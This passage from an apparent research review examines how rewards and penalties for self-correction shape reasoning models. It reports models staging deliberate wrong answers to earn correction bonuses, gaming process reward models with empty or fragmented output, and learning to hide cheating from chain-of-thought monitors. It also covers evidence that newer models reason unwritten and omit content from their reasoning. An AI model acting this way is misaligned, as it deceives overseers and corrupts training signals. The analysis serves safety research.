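Ding and colleagues attribute their variant to SRPO, but its totals differ from those that Wan and colleagues published. SRPO would produce the variant's totals if the 0.5 went to a right second answer instead of a right first one. A corrected mistake then earns 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, while keeping a right answer still earns 0.75. The rewards for reflection are the same in both versions, so moving the 0.5 is enough to make correcting a mistake earn more than keeping a right answer.

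Ding and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text, to write two solutions separated by a special marker. When they rewarded only the final answer, the two solutions stayed almost equally accurate, so the model did not learn to correct itself. They then switched to a variant that gave a larger reward for corrections. After about 200 training steps, the model was giving wrong first answers despite reasoning correctly.

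In the one printed example, the model has to find the length of line AB, given that AB and AC are in the ratio 2:5 and AC is 25. In its first solution, the model calculates 10, checks it against the ratio and writes that the correct answer is option B, but then submits option D. After the marker, it repeats the calculation and submits option B, which earns 1 instead of 0.75.

The model had already found the answer, so the repair was almost certain to succeed. Under this reward, staging a mistake increases the expected reward if more than three-quarters of repairs succeed. Staging also made training unstable, and eventually reduced the accuracy of the second answers too.

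The evidence consists of training curves and one printed example, all from a single 8-billion-parameter model. Ding and colleagues do not say what share of its first answers the model staged. But the example is unusually clear, because the model's working contradicts the answer that follows it.

### Masking the mistake from credit

Octopus keeps the reward that caused the problem but masks the first answer, leaving its tokens out of the training update. The model still reads the first answer when it writes the second, but the reward doesn't make the first answer more or less likely.

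The training has four steps:

1. The model learns the format from 10,000 examples. Its own solution comes first, then the marker, then a complete new solution from a larger model that has seen the right answer.
2. For each training question, the model writes eight responses in this format. The trainer splits them at the marker and recombines the halves, which gives 64 possible pairs. It keeps the eight originals and adds eight pairs, aiming for a balance of right and wrong final answers and choosing wrong-then-right pairs first.
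3. In Stage I, the trainer masks every first answer and penalises the model if its first answers drift from those of a reference model. Only the second answers earn reward, so the model practises correction without learning to make mistakes.
4. In Stage II, the trainer removes this penalty and unmasks the first answer only if both answers are right or both are wrong.

The recombination is necessary because real corrections are rare. When Ding and colleagues added the word "Wait" to the end of a reasoning model's answers, the model changed a wrong answer to a right one in only 0.3% of cases. Even with prompts for corrections during reinforcement learning, the rate stayed below 1%. But a model that answers the same question eight times often produces both right and wrong answers, so the trainer can build corrections from those.

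Suppose the correct answer is 60. If a Stage II response gives 70 and then 60, training reinforces the second solution and ignores the first, so it doesn't reinforce the mistake. If the response gives 60 both times, training can reinforce both solutions, and if it gives 70 both times, training can discourage both. If it gives 60 and then 70, masking prevents the correct first solution from being penalized for the error in the second.

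Masking prevents training from directly reinforcing the mistakes, but training can still make right first answers less likely. GRPO and the related algorithm used here compare each response's reward with its group's average. When half the group's final answers are wrong, that average is at most about 0.5, so a response that was right both times is well above it. But when all eight original responses end in right answers, every recombined pair does too. If some of their first answers are wrong, the group contains a mixture of 0.75 and 1 rewards, so its average is above 0.75. Responses that were right both times then fall below average, and because their first answers are unmasked, training makes those answers less likely. Rewarding two right answers at least as much as a correction would fix this.

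This gap cannot have done much harm, because the final model performed well. Octopus averaged 71.7% on seven image-and-text benchmarks, compared with 62.2% for the original model and 70.7% for the best comparison method, which rewarded only final answers and took longer to train. The average fell to 69.8% without Stage I and to 67.4% without the recombined pairs. Choosing the pairs at random gave 68.6%, so the extra corrections mattered more than the extra training examples. In a separate test on one benchmark, second answers were more accurate than first ones, and further rounds of correction raised accuracy again.

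### Scoring each attempt and each check

*S2R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared process-level and outcome-level training for self-correction on text-only mathematics. Its models attempt a problem and then check the attempt. They try again if they find an error and stop if they don't.

The researchers first fine-tuned each model on three to five thousand solutions built from its own failed attempts. They left the wrong attempts out of the training objective, so the models learned only the checks and the last, correct attempt. Octopus later used the same kind of masking in reinforcement learning.

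They then compared two reward schemes. The outcome-level scheme gives the whole response +1 if its last answer is right and −1 otherwise, so a wrong attempt in an eventually correct response shares in the positive reward. The process-level scheme gives every attempt +1 or −1 for its answer, and every check +1 or −1 for its verdict. For a response that corrects 70 to 60, the rewards are:

| Part of the response | Process-level reward |
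|---|---|
| Attempt ending at 70 | −1 |
| Check that rejects 70 | +1 |
| Attempt ending at 60 | +1 |
| Check that accepts 60 | +1 |

These add up to 2, the same as for one right attempt and one correct check. A model trained on the sum would neither gain nor lose by deliberately making an error and then correcting it. But Ma and colleagues credit each part separately, comparing its reward with the average for parts that follow the same sequence of earlier rewards. They therefore compare a wrong first attempt only with other first attempts, so a successful correction afterward doesn't improve its credit.

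The two schemes produced similar average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Fine-tuning only | Process-level | Outcome-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.7% | 38.2% | 40.3% |
| Qwen2-7B | 42.4% | 44.2% | 44.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 59.3% | 62.0% | 62.4% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that outcome-level training generally works better, and suggest that it lets stronger models explore without having to get every attempt right. The evidence is thin, because only the Llama difference is larger than half a point, and half of that difference comes from three problems on a 40-problem competition test. When the researchers trained on stored solutions instead of new ones, the process-level scheme scored 0.4 points higher for Qwen2.5-Math and 0.2 points lower for Qwen2.

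In Qwen2.5-Math, process-level training improved the overall accuracy of the checks more than outcome-level training did. Outcome-level training more consistently improved how many wrong answers the checks caught and how often the answers they accepted were right, the two things that most affect the final answer. Under both schemes, the model corrected more wrong answers and changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. Discouraging each wrong attempt therefore did not prevent these models from learning to correct themselves.

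### Why a right final answer is not a sufficient condition

Gating, the safeguard mentioned earlier, rewards good behaviour only when the final answer is right. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes the failure that prompted this safeguard. Verma trained an agent to answer questions by searching for information. The reward added a score for the answer to separate scores for using sources, avoiding needless searches and writing valid commands. By step 1,000, the total reward had risen to about 0.50, but the share of held-out questions with an exactly right answer had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%.

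Verma replaced the sum with

reward = a + a × σ(a) × b

where a measures from 0 to 1 how closely the answer matches the reference, b is the combined behaviour score, and σ is the logistic function, a smooth curve that rises from 0.5 at a = 0 to 0.73 at a = 1. A wrong answer now earns nothing for good behaviour, while a fully right one earns 73% of the behaviour score. This stopped the agent from trading accuracy for behaviour.

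It would not stop a model from making mistakes on purpose in order to correct them. Suppose b includes a bonus of 0.25 for correcting a mistake. A model that writes 70 and then corrects it to 60 still gets the final answer right, so its reward is 0.73 × 0.25, or about 0.18, higher than that of a model that writes 60 straight away.

The variant that Ding and colleagues tested rewarded a correction only if the second answer was right, and two wrong answers earned nothing. The model still learned to stage errors because the reward for being right the first time was too small. SRPO provides a sufficient reward by attaching 0.5 to a correct first answer. SCoRe and S2R instead prevent the reward for the correction from being credited to the mistake.

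Verma warns that gating also gives a model little guidance on hard problems. If the model almost never reaches a right answer, the gate blocks nearly all of the behaviour reward. For example, a correction that fixes only one of two errors would get no behaviour reward.

### Text-only and newer models

The best-documented case of staging comes from a model that reads images, but staging doesn't seem to require images. The printed example can be solved from the text alone, and the incentive depends only on the reward. The exploit noted earlier in the codebase of *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* also suggests this, since that paper's experiments use text-only models, but the paper doesn't report which reward produced the exploit or how often it occurred.

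The same paper includes an independent rerun of SCoRe with α = 10. It compares SCoRe with training for accuracy alone and with the paper's own method, Self-Disagreement, which never rewards a correction more than being right both times. The table gives average accuracy on nine benchmarks, before and after each model was given its own counter-argument.

| Training | Qwen3-8B, first answer | Qwen3-8B, final answer | Gemma-2 9B, first answer | Gemma-2 9B, final answer |
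|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 50.0% | 27.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy alone | 54.1% | 50.1% | 37.0% | 23.1% |
| SCoRe | 55.3% | 53.2% | 32.9% | 31.5% |
| Self-Disagreement | 55.6% | 55.9% | 36.9% | 37.8% |

SCoRe's first answers improved on both models, so it did not cause widespread staging here either. On Gemma, they ended about four points below the first answers from accuracy training. That gap is weak evidence of staging, because results varied widely between runs and SCoRe's first stage, which takes up half of the training, is designed to keep first attempts close to the original model's.

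The strength of this test of staging depends on how the rerun assigned rewards to the two attempts. According to the paper, rewards were per turn, "with no discounting across turns". If each attempt received only its own reward, as in the original SCoRe, models never gained by staging. If the second attempt's reward also counted in full towards the first, staging could have earned a reward of 11 instead of 2, and the lack of a clear decline in first answers would be much stronger evidence that models do not easily find the exploit.

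On first answers, Self-Disagreement scored at worst about a point below accuracy training, and it gave the best final answers on both models. Most of this improvement came from defending right answers. In a separate test with counter-arguments from 17 models, the trained Qwen model kept its answer in 88.9% of cases where it was right and the challenger was wrong, up from 53.3%. But when the challenger was right and the model was wrong, it reached the right answer only 53.3% of the time, down from 84.1%. Gemma changed in the same way. As with SCoRe on MATH, rewarding corrections mainly taught the models when not to change an answer.

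None of these experiments trained a frontier model from 2026. The Gemini models that Kumar and colleagues trained were commercial systems, but they are now at least two generations out of date. Newer models might be more vulnerable to a badly ordered reward, because the more reliably a model corrects its mistakes, the smaller the bonus needed to make staging mistakes worthwhile. Newer models also get more problems right at the first attempt, which leaves fewer genuine mistakes to correct and makes staging the main way to earn the bonus.

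## What happens when corrected mistakes are penalised in training?

Penalising S3, the false total of 70, is attractive because a model that makes fewer mistakes has less to repair and can write shorter solutions. It might also get more answers right. Nyandwi and colleagues found that solutions without reasoning failures were nearly always right, and Feng and colleagues raised success rates by deleting abandoned branches. A penalty on the mistake also removes the incentive to make one deliberately in order to correct it.

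A model that loses reward for every wrong step may stop trying approaches it is unsure of, and on hard problems those may be the only ones that work. The penalty may also discourage S4, the correction, along with S3. Suppose a scheme gives 1 for a clean right solution, 0.5 for a right solution that contains a mistake, and 0 for a wrong answer. A model tries the divisibility problem eight times and writes five clean solutions, one corrected solution and two wrong ones. The group's average reward is 0.69, so under GRPO every token in the corrected solution gets an advantage of −0.44. Training therefore makes S4 less likely, even though S4 corrected the mistake. The wrong solutions get −1.60, though, so training discourages stopping at 70 more than it discourages S4.

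### A penalty that grows with ability

*Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (He, Mu and colleagues, 2025) describes TP-GRPO, a scheme that addresses both objections. It penalises the mistake but not the correction, and the penalty is smaller on problems that are hard for the model.

A second language model reads each solution that has a right answer. It looks for a step that recognises an error, traces the error back to the earliest step that caused it, and judges the steps in between. He et al. count the step that recognises the error as correct, so that training does not suppress self-correction. S3 is therefore marked wrong and S4 right. The trainer then merges neighbouring steps with the same verdict into one "thought", so that a model cannot get more reward by splitting a correct step into several.

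The size of the reward depends on how often the model solves the problem:

r = α × share of the group's attempts that reach the right answer

The experiments use α = 1. Each correct thought earns +r and each wrong thought earns −r, except that the last thought earns only A, the usual GRPO advantage for the final answer. Each token's credit is the sum of all rewards from that point to the end of the solution. For the corrected solution, this gives:

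- S1 and S2: r − r + A = A
- S3: −r + A
- S4 and S5: A

The +r for S1 and S2 cancels the penalty that would otherwise count against them, so only S3 loses credit. How much it loses varies with the success rate:

| Right attempts out of eight | Credit for S1, S2, S4 and S5 | Penalty | Credit for S3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | 0.13 | +2.52 |
| 4 | +1.00 | 0.50 | +0.50 |
| 6 | +0.58 | 0.75 | −0.17 |
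| 7 | +0.38 | 0.88 | −0.50 |
| 8 | 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |

S3's credit turns negative when the model gets more than about 68% of its attempts right. Below that rate, training still reinforces the mistake, though less than the rest of the solution. When all eight attempts succeed, ordinary GRPO provides no training signal because every reward is the same, but this scheme still discourages S3.

He and colleagues trained two reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks:

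| Model | Before training | Final-answer reward only | With penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 48.1% | 49.6% (850 steps) | 50.1% (140 steps) |
| 7 billion parameters | 63.8% | 65.3% (400 steps) | 67.2% (214 steps) |

The accuracy gains over the final-answer reward are small, and He and colleagues mainly claim that training needs far fewer steps. Part of that saving arises because the step count leaves out the many solutions they sample and judge but then discard. They also held the comparison models close to their starting point, because training was unstable otherwise, but did not do this for the models trained with penalties. For the smaller model, they chose the 140-step version partly by its score on one of the test sets. The results don't measure the length of solutions, so they don't show whether the penalty made reasoning shorter.

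This experiment is unusually relevant because its training solutions certainly contained corrected mistakes. He and colleagues kept only solutions with at least one process reward. A right solution with no detected mistake is a single thought and gets no process reward, so every right solution they kept contained a mistake that the model later recognised. But the filter works against the purpose of the penalty. If the model solves a problem half the time, S3 in the corrected solution gets +0.50, while the filter removes a clean solution from training, so it gets no reinforcement. He and colleagues also excluded right solutions with fewer than 4,096 characters of reasoning, which a scheme for shorter reasoning should encourage most.

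Removing the process rewards from correct solutions lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 33.1% to 30.0% on AIME 2024 and from 25.6% to 25.0% on AIME 2025. This also filtered more solutions out of training, so the drop may not come from losing the penalty. Making the penalty depend on ability is sensible, but the ablations do not compare it with a fixed penalty, so it is unclear how much of the result it explains.

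The choice of judge made little difference. On four of the benchmarks, the smaller model averaged 51.6% with a 32-billion-parameter judge and 51.3% with a 4-billion-parameter one. The judge's task is mostly reading comprehension, because the solution usually states where it went wrong. A mistake that the model drops without comment can therefore escape the penalty, which creates an incentive to conceal mistakes.

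### Where the penalty falls

Other schemes spread the penalty differently. PURE, the lowest-score method from *Stop Summation*, also has a rule for crediting individual steps:

credit for a step = the lowest score in the solution, up to and including the worst step; 0 after it

If the PRM gives S3 a score of −0.8, then S1, S2 and S3 all get −0.8, while S4 and S5 get 0, before the trainer compares them with the group's other attempts. *Stop Summation* justifies this on the grounds that the earlier steps led the model to write the worst one, and the later steps cannot change the minimum. S4 therefore earns nothing for repairing the solution. S1 and S2 are penalised even though they are correct, a problem that He and colleagues' balancing rewards prevent.

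A scheme can also leave successful corrections alone. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, use a PRM only when the final answer is wrong, and only to find the first error. The reward behind each token is:

- 1 if the final answer is right
- α if the answer is wrong but the token comes before the first error
- 0 if the answer is wrong and the token belongs to the first error or anything after it

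The experiments use α = 0.5. The corrected solution ends at 60, so S3 and S4 get the same reward as every step of a clean solution. The scheme therefore does not penalise a mistake that the model corrects before reaching a right answer.

A valid correction is also penalised if the model makes another mistake later. Suppose that after S4 the model misreads the question, subtracts 60 from 100 and answers 40. S1 and S2 get 0.5, and everything from S3 onwards gets 0, including the correction in S4. The trainer then subtracts the group's average, so the penalty also depends on the model's ability. If two of eight attempts are right, and about a third of each failed attempt comes before its first error, the average is 0.38. S1 and S2 then get +0.12 and S4 gets −0.38. If six attempts are right, the average rises to 0.79, so S1 and S2 get −0.29 and S4 gets −0.79. For a more capable model, Liu and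 colleagues recommend raising any negative value before the first error to zero, but this would not change S4's value because S4 comes after the first error.

The PRM can also flag an error too early, which discourages the correct steps that follow the flag. On ProcessBench solutions with wrong answers, it found the first error exactly 63% of the time and flagged an earlier step 25% of the time. Liu and colleagues consider early flags harmless because they never lead to a reward for a wrong step.

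Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, penalise errors through what they call Conditional Reward Modeling. Their reward model estimates h(t), the probability that step t makes the right answer unreachable, given that no earlier step has done so. The reward for the step is

log(1 − h(t))

These rewards sum to the logarithm of the estimated probability that the whole solution is sound, which amounts to the product rule for combining step scores. If h is 0.05 for a right step and 0.95 for S3, the total reward is −0.21 for the clean solution and −3.20 for the corrected one.

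By this definition, S3 should not count as an error if the model is likely to recover from it. Training partly reflects that, because it lowers h for every step of a solution with a right answer. But if the reward model flags S3, no later step can make up the lost reward. Zhang and colleagues present the reward as potential-based shaping, where the potential is the logarithm of the probability that the solution is sound so far. This potential can never rise, so S4 can earn at most zero for the recovery, whereas it earned +0.6 when the potential was the chance of success.

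In two examples from Zhang and colleagues, the model's score drops at the first error and stays low. The later steps are also wrong, so the low scores are correct, but the examples do not show how the model would score a real correction. The model's training data came from *Math-Shepherd*, whose solutions are short and seldom recover from an error.

### Gaming a penalty

The results for PURE partly support the argument that a penalty leaves less room for gaming. When the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the sum of the step scores, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen to around 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. When they used the lowest step score instead, training stayed stable for over 200 steps, and the best version of the model reached 49.3%.

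At about step 270, that model also began to exploit the PRM. Its reward kept rising while its share of right answers fell sharply, because it had learned to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The PRM gave these responses high scores because it scores each step without information about whether more steps follow. Judging a solution by its worst step encourages this behaviour, since a response without mathematics has no mathematical mistakes to penalise. *Stop Summation* reports that this happened in every run that used only the PRM's scores.

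Rewarding correct final answers on about 800 of the 8,000 training problems prevented this failure and gave the highest average accuracy, 53.3%. Nearly all of that improvement comes from one 40-problem benchmark, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. On the other four benchmarks, average accuracy was between 45.3% and 46.0% whether training used the PRM alone, final answers alone or both. The evidence that the PRM speeds up training is stronger, since training with it took only about 30% as many steps to match the accuracy of training on final answers.

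Final-answer rewards did not prevent every collapse. In a run with a different model and doubled process rewards, some long, highly repetitive solutions happened to end in right answers. Within five updates, the model repeated itself so much that its accuracy fell steeply. Repetition, like an empty reflection, does not always contain a false statement, so a scheme that penalises only mistakes can miss it.

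Liu and colleagues found another kind of gaming. When they rewarded everything before the first error, the model learned to split its work into many small steps, so that more text came before the step with the mistake. In one example, the model used 26 steps for a short algebra problem. They reduced this by withholding the reward from the last stretch of correct text before the error, equal in length to the question. Average accuracy rose from 34.4% to 35.4%.

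Zhang and colleagues report no such collapse with their reward, even without checking final answers. Their model averaged 48.5% over six benchmarks, compared with 43.7% for training on final answers alone and 42.2% for PURE without final answers. Results on individual benchmarks are noisy. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model solved 13 when trained with the reward model alone and 10 when final answers were added.

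### Exploration and reflection

One way to measure lost exploration is to let a model try each problem many times and count the problems it solves at least once. If training has narrowed the range of approaches that the model uses, accuracy on a single attempt may rise while this figure stalls or falls. Liu and colleagues measured both on AIME 2024 and 2025, comparing their scheme with ordinary GRPO:

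| Model | GRPO, one attempt | First-error scheme, one attempt | GRPO, 128 attempts | First-error scheme, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 15.4% | 17.4% | 49.9% | 53.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 19.1% | 20.5% | 53.3% | 59.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.1% | 29.5% | 68.1% | 70.6% |

The scheme did better in both respects, although Qwen3-4B did slightly worse with it than with GRPO when given 8 or 16 attempts. Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to keeping good beginnings. GRPO discourages every step of a failed attempt, including a promising start that the model could have continued successfully. The results show that penalising the later part of failed solutions need not reduce exploration. They do not show what happens when corrected mistakes in successful solutions are penalised, because the scheme does not penalise them.

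A scheme that Liu and colleagues used for comparison does penalise corrected mistakes. Its reward gives 80% of the weight to the PRM's mean step score and 20% to a right answer. With the step scores used earlier, a clean solution earns 0.96 and the corrected one 0.82, and the lower reward applies to every token, including those in S4. Each of the three models had an average score 1.4 to 3.1 points lower with this scheme than with GRPO. With 128 attempts, two of the models solved fewer problems than with GRPO and the third solved slightly more. Qwen3-4B-Base solved 46.5% in those 128 attempts, just below the 47.0% it solved before training. This fits the objection about lost exploration, but the scheme also rewards wrong solutions for their sound steps, which could equally explain the poor results.

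Liu and colleagues also tested whether good beginnings are worth keeping. They took failed attempts at the 30 problems of AIME 2025, cut each off before its first error and had the model continue from there 32 times. For eight problems that the model had failed in all 32 original attempts, at least one continuation succeeded. The comparison favours the good beginnings, because each of these problems could get up to 1,024 continuations, compared with 32 original attempts.

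Their theoretical argument goes further, but it assumes that mistakes can't be corrected. It models reasoning as a series of two-way choices with only one correct path, so nothing after the first error is worth reinforcing. For a solution of H steps, learning from final answers then takes a number of attempts that grows roughly as 2^H / H, whereas rewarding the part before the first error takes a number roughly proportional to H. The experiments may also have included few corrected mistakes. The models wrote numbered steps in at most 4,096 tokens, and none was running in a long-reasoning mode, so they probably backtracked much less than the models that He and colleagues trained.

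He and colleagues protect exploration in failed solutions as well. Their judge compares the chain of thought with the short written answer that follows it. Thoughts that the answer uses keep the full negative advantage, while abandoned ones get zero advantage. If a model tries a promising method, drops it and fails with another, training does not discourage the first method. Liu and colleagues' scheme instead penalises everything after the first error, including a sound new approach that the model did not finish.

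Zhang and colleagues counted phrases such as "wait", "recheck" and "let's verify" per 1,000 tokens as a sign of self-correction during training. Under their reward, this count rose steadily along with accuracy on MATH problems. It barely grew under two other PRM-based rewards, but those runs had collapsed into repetition, so they are a poor comparison. When they instead used 1 − h(t) without the logarithm as the reward, responses became very short and the reflective phrases disappeared.

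The rising count shows that a model can write more reflective language under a reward that never gives credit for correcting mistakes. It is weaker evidence that the model corrected more mistakes, because the counted phrases include "however" and "alternatively", which are common in solutions that contain no mistakes.

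## How do penalties and bonuses affect honest, visible self-correction?

A solution that contains S3 and S4 shows a reader that the model was ready to accept 70, that the double count changed the result, and that the model may make the same mistake in other counting problems. The clean solution gives the same answer without this information.

People who oversee AI systems depend on such information. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Mistakes come first in the primer's list of things overseers may need to detect. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, argues that reasoning in human language gives overseers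 an unusual opportunity, but warns that it may be fragile and asks developers to consider how their decisions affect it.

Either rewarding or penalising steps can make retractions less informative. Suppose a model changes its mind in 20 of 100 solutions and openly retracts the earlier step each time. If a penalty cuts the visible retractions to five but the model still changes its mind as often, an overseer misses 15 of the 20 cases. If a bonus instead leads the model to stage and retract 30 additional errors, the overseer sees 50 retractions, of which only 40% reflect a real change of mind.

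### Why a penalty can favour silence

A penalty applies only to mistakes that the scorer finds. Results from He and colleagues suggested that an open retraction makes a mistake easy to find.

Suppose a right answer earns 1 and the trainer deducts 0.5 if the scorer finds a mistake. The scorer finds 95% of openly retracted mistakes and 40% of those that the model silently drops. The average rewards are then:

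- Clean solution: 1
- Mistake dropped in silence: 1 − 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.80
- Mistake openly retracted: 1 − 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.525

Training favours the clean solution most, as the designer intended. But when the model does make a mistake, training also favours dropping it without comment. To prevent this, the designer could add a credit c for an open retraction. If p is the penalty, and d(open) and d(silent) are the chances that the scorer finds each kind of mistake, the credit must satisfy

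p × (d(open) − d(silent)) ≤ c ≤ p × d(open)

Here the credit c must be between 0.275 and 0.475. If it is smaller, the reasoner scores higher by silently dropping a mistake than by correcting it openly, and if it is larger, the reasoner can raise its score by staging an error. If the scorer never finds silently dropped mistakes, the lower limit rises to 0.475, which leaves the designer no margin.

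A model usually writes S3 without recognising that it is false, so it has no known error to conceal at that point. By the time it writes S4, it has recognised the error. A penalty that depends on finding S4 therefore penalises the most candid part of the solution, even if the trainer nominally attaches the penalty to S3.

However, a model that shows fewer mistakes isn't necessarily less honest. A student who notices the double count before writing anything down hasn't hidden a mistake from the teacher, and neither has a model that has learned to subtract the multiples of 10 straight away. But the scorer gets the same text whether the model avoided the error or made it in unwritten computation and then fixed it. Only the second case leaves out something an overseer would want to know.

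### Why a bonus can turn corrections into a performance

A bonus creates the opposite problem by rewarding false signs of doubt. The model that Ding and colleagues trained before developing Octopus worked out the right option, submitted a wrong one, and then retracted it. An overseer who trusted the retraction would have wrongly concluded that the model had been unsure.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models exploit flawed rewards, explains why scorers have trouble preventing this. A scorer compresses everything people care about into one number, so different behaviours can receive the same score. In the survey's example, a flawed scorer rates a valid proof and a fabricated argument equally. Training then favours whichever is easier to produce. A scorer that reads only the text will therefore give an honest S3 and S4 the same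 score as a staged pair, which is often easier to produce.

### Training against a monitor

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025) reports the best-known experiment on concealment. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on programming tasks in which it could cheat, for example by making the tests pass without solving the problem. They lowered the reward when a second model, the monitor, found signs of cheating in the chain of thought. Limited training against the monitor reduced cheating and improved the model's real performance. After more training, the model still cheated often, but its chain of thought no longer revealed the intention, so the monitor missed it.

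Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, list four later studies that also found that reasoning became less revealing under pressure from a monitor. They cite another that found the same effect when the reward for the reasoning conflicts with the reward for the output.

That last condition helps in applying these results to corrected mistakes. In the OpenAI experiment, cheating earned reward and writing about it lost reward, so the model could collect the most by cheating without mentioning it. A model that can solve the divisibility problem without mistakes faces no such conflict, because going straight to 60 earns the answer reward and avoids the penalty. The conflict appears on hard problems, where the model may need to write down a wrong attempt to find the right one. Hiding mistakes is therefore most likely to increase reward on the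 problems where open correction is most useful. This is another reason to reduce the penalty on hard problems, as He and colleagues do.

Honest slips also differ from the misbehaviour in these studies. Baker and colleagues penalised signs of an intention to cheat, and a model can omit those signs and still cheat. S3 is part of the calculation, so a model that leaves it out has to do that part some other way. The cheating was also rewarded, whereas a slip brings no reward in itself. These differences suggest that a penalty on slips would produce less concealment than a penalty on thoughts about cheating, but the monitor experiments can't show how much less.

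The schemes covered earlier provide only indirect evidence. Reflective phrases became more common under Zhang and colleagues' penalty, which counts somewhat against the idea that penalties quickly suppress visible doubt but doesn't show whether the model reported the mistakes it had noticed. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same problems, penalise mistakes in only one, and compare how often each openly retracts an error it has demonstrably recognised. To create such cases, researchers could plant a false step partway through a solution and check whether the model contradicts it, abandons it without comment or continues from it.

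### Newer models need less written working

Older models relied heavily on writing out their steps. If a model has to write down 70 before it can detect the double count, omitting S3 removes its chance to correct the mistake. This protected visible corrections, because training that removed them would also have lowered accuracy.

The protection is getting weaker. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI reported that several properties that make systems monitorable were weakening in the models it tested before release. In the technical report behind that announcement, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some were weakening faster than they had expected.

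One of those properties is the need to write out reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without written working. For the models AISI had tested before, the limit was about six minutes. Both times are estimates of problem difficulty. Counting the multiples of 2 and 5 up to 100 is far easier than the problems at either level, so a current model could probably make and fix the double count without writing any of it down.

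OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measures how much a model can do without a chain of thought and how well it can control what its chain of thought contains. The first ability improves when the base model gets better at predicting text, and with some architectural changes. The second can increase with reinforcement learning and with training on text written by other models. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more capable. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence that better text prediction consistently improves a model's ability to work without writing out its reasoning.

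Earlier in 2026, the evidence on whether models can control their chains of thought was more reassuring. OpenAI had found that several leading models were surprisingly poor at this, and that they got worse with more post-training and longer thinking. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI's newer results show that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still have difficulty sustaining this over tens of thousands of words. These tests used explicit instructions, so they do not show how often models leave things out in ordinary use. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, which reports that on OpenAI's standard evaluations, Astra's chain of thought contained less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models.

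These trends change the likely effect of a penalty on written mistakes. A model that must reason in writing can avoid the penalty mainly by making fewer mistakes or wording them more cautiously. A model that can do much of the work unwritten can also write only the steps it keeps. Training can teach this without anyone intending it, because among many attempts at a problem, those in which the error was never written down score higher and become more common.

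A penalty that shortens reasoning may also remove evidence that monitors could use, even if every remaining sentence is true. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an evaluation of how well monitors can detect properties of a model's behaviour, found that longer chains of thought are typically easier to monitor, and that monitors given the reasoning did better than those given only actions. Longer reasoning does not guarantee better monitoring, however, because empty reflections add length without recording any change of mind.

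### Rewarding an honest report separately

Some researchers avoid this conflict by separating the reward for candour from the reward for the answer. OpenAI has trained models to follow an answer with a "confession", a second output that reports how well the answer met the task's requirements. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain that only honesty affects the reward for the confession. A model that cheated on the task keeps any reward it got by cheating, and can earn more by admitting that it cheated.

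A model might learn to deceive the judge of its confession as well as the scorer of its task. Barak and colleagues argue that honesty will usually be easier, using a hard programming task as an example. If the model has a 10% chance of solving the task and a 50% chance of fooling the scorer, cheating earns more reward on average. But once it has cheated, it can easily show how, and the judge can easily check that specific admission. Even if a false denial would fool the judge half the time, honesty earns more reward as long as the judge accepts a true admission more than half the time.

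They tested this argument by training a model against a deliberately weak judge. The model had to write text whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, so the model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence regardless of its real length. During training, the judge became less accurate at detecting such violations in the answers. The same judge also scored the confessions, yet their accuracy rose to nearly 100%. In one example, the model annotated its sentences with false word counts and then reported that it had not met the requirement.

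A confession about the divisibility problem might read: "I first got 70 because I counted the multiples of 10 twice, then corrected it." The reward should depend on whether this report is accurate, and an accurate report of no mistakes should earn just as much, so that a model gains nothing by staging an error. If a right answer earns 1 and an accurate report earns 0.25, both the clean solution and the corrected one can earn 1.25. A model that gets the right answer but leaves out a correction, or invents one, earns 1.

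The separation has to hold in both directions. If the trainer used the reports to find mistakes and then deducted 0.5 for each, an honest report of S3 would gain 0.25 and lose 0.5, so the model would do better by leaving the mistake out. A developer can still use the reports to study where a model tends to make mistakes, as long as admitting them does not lower the model's training reward.

Confessions seem better suited to corrected mistakes than to undetected ones. Barak and colleagues found that models were less likely to confess when they had broken a requirement out of confusion than when they had done so intentionally. A model that stops at 70 may report no errors because it hasn't detected any, whereas one that has written S4 has already identified the mistake and only has to report it.

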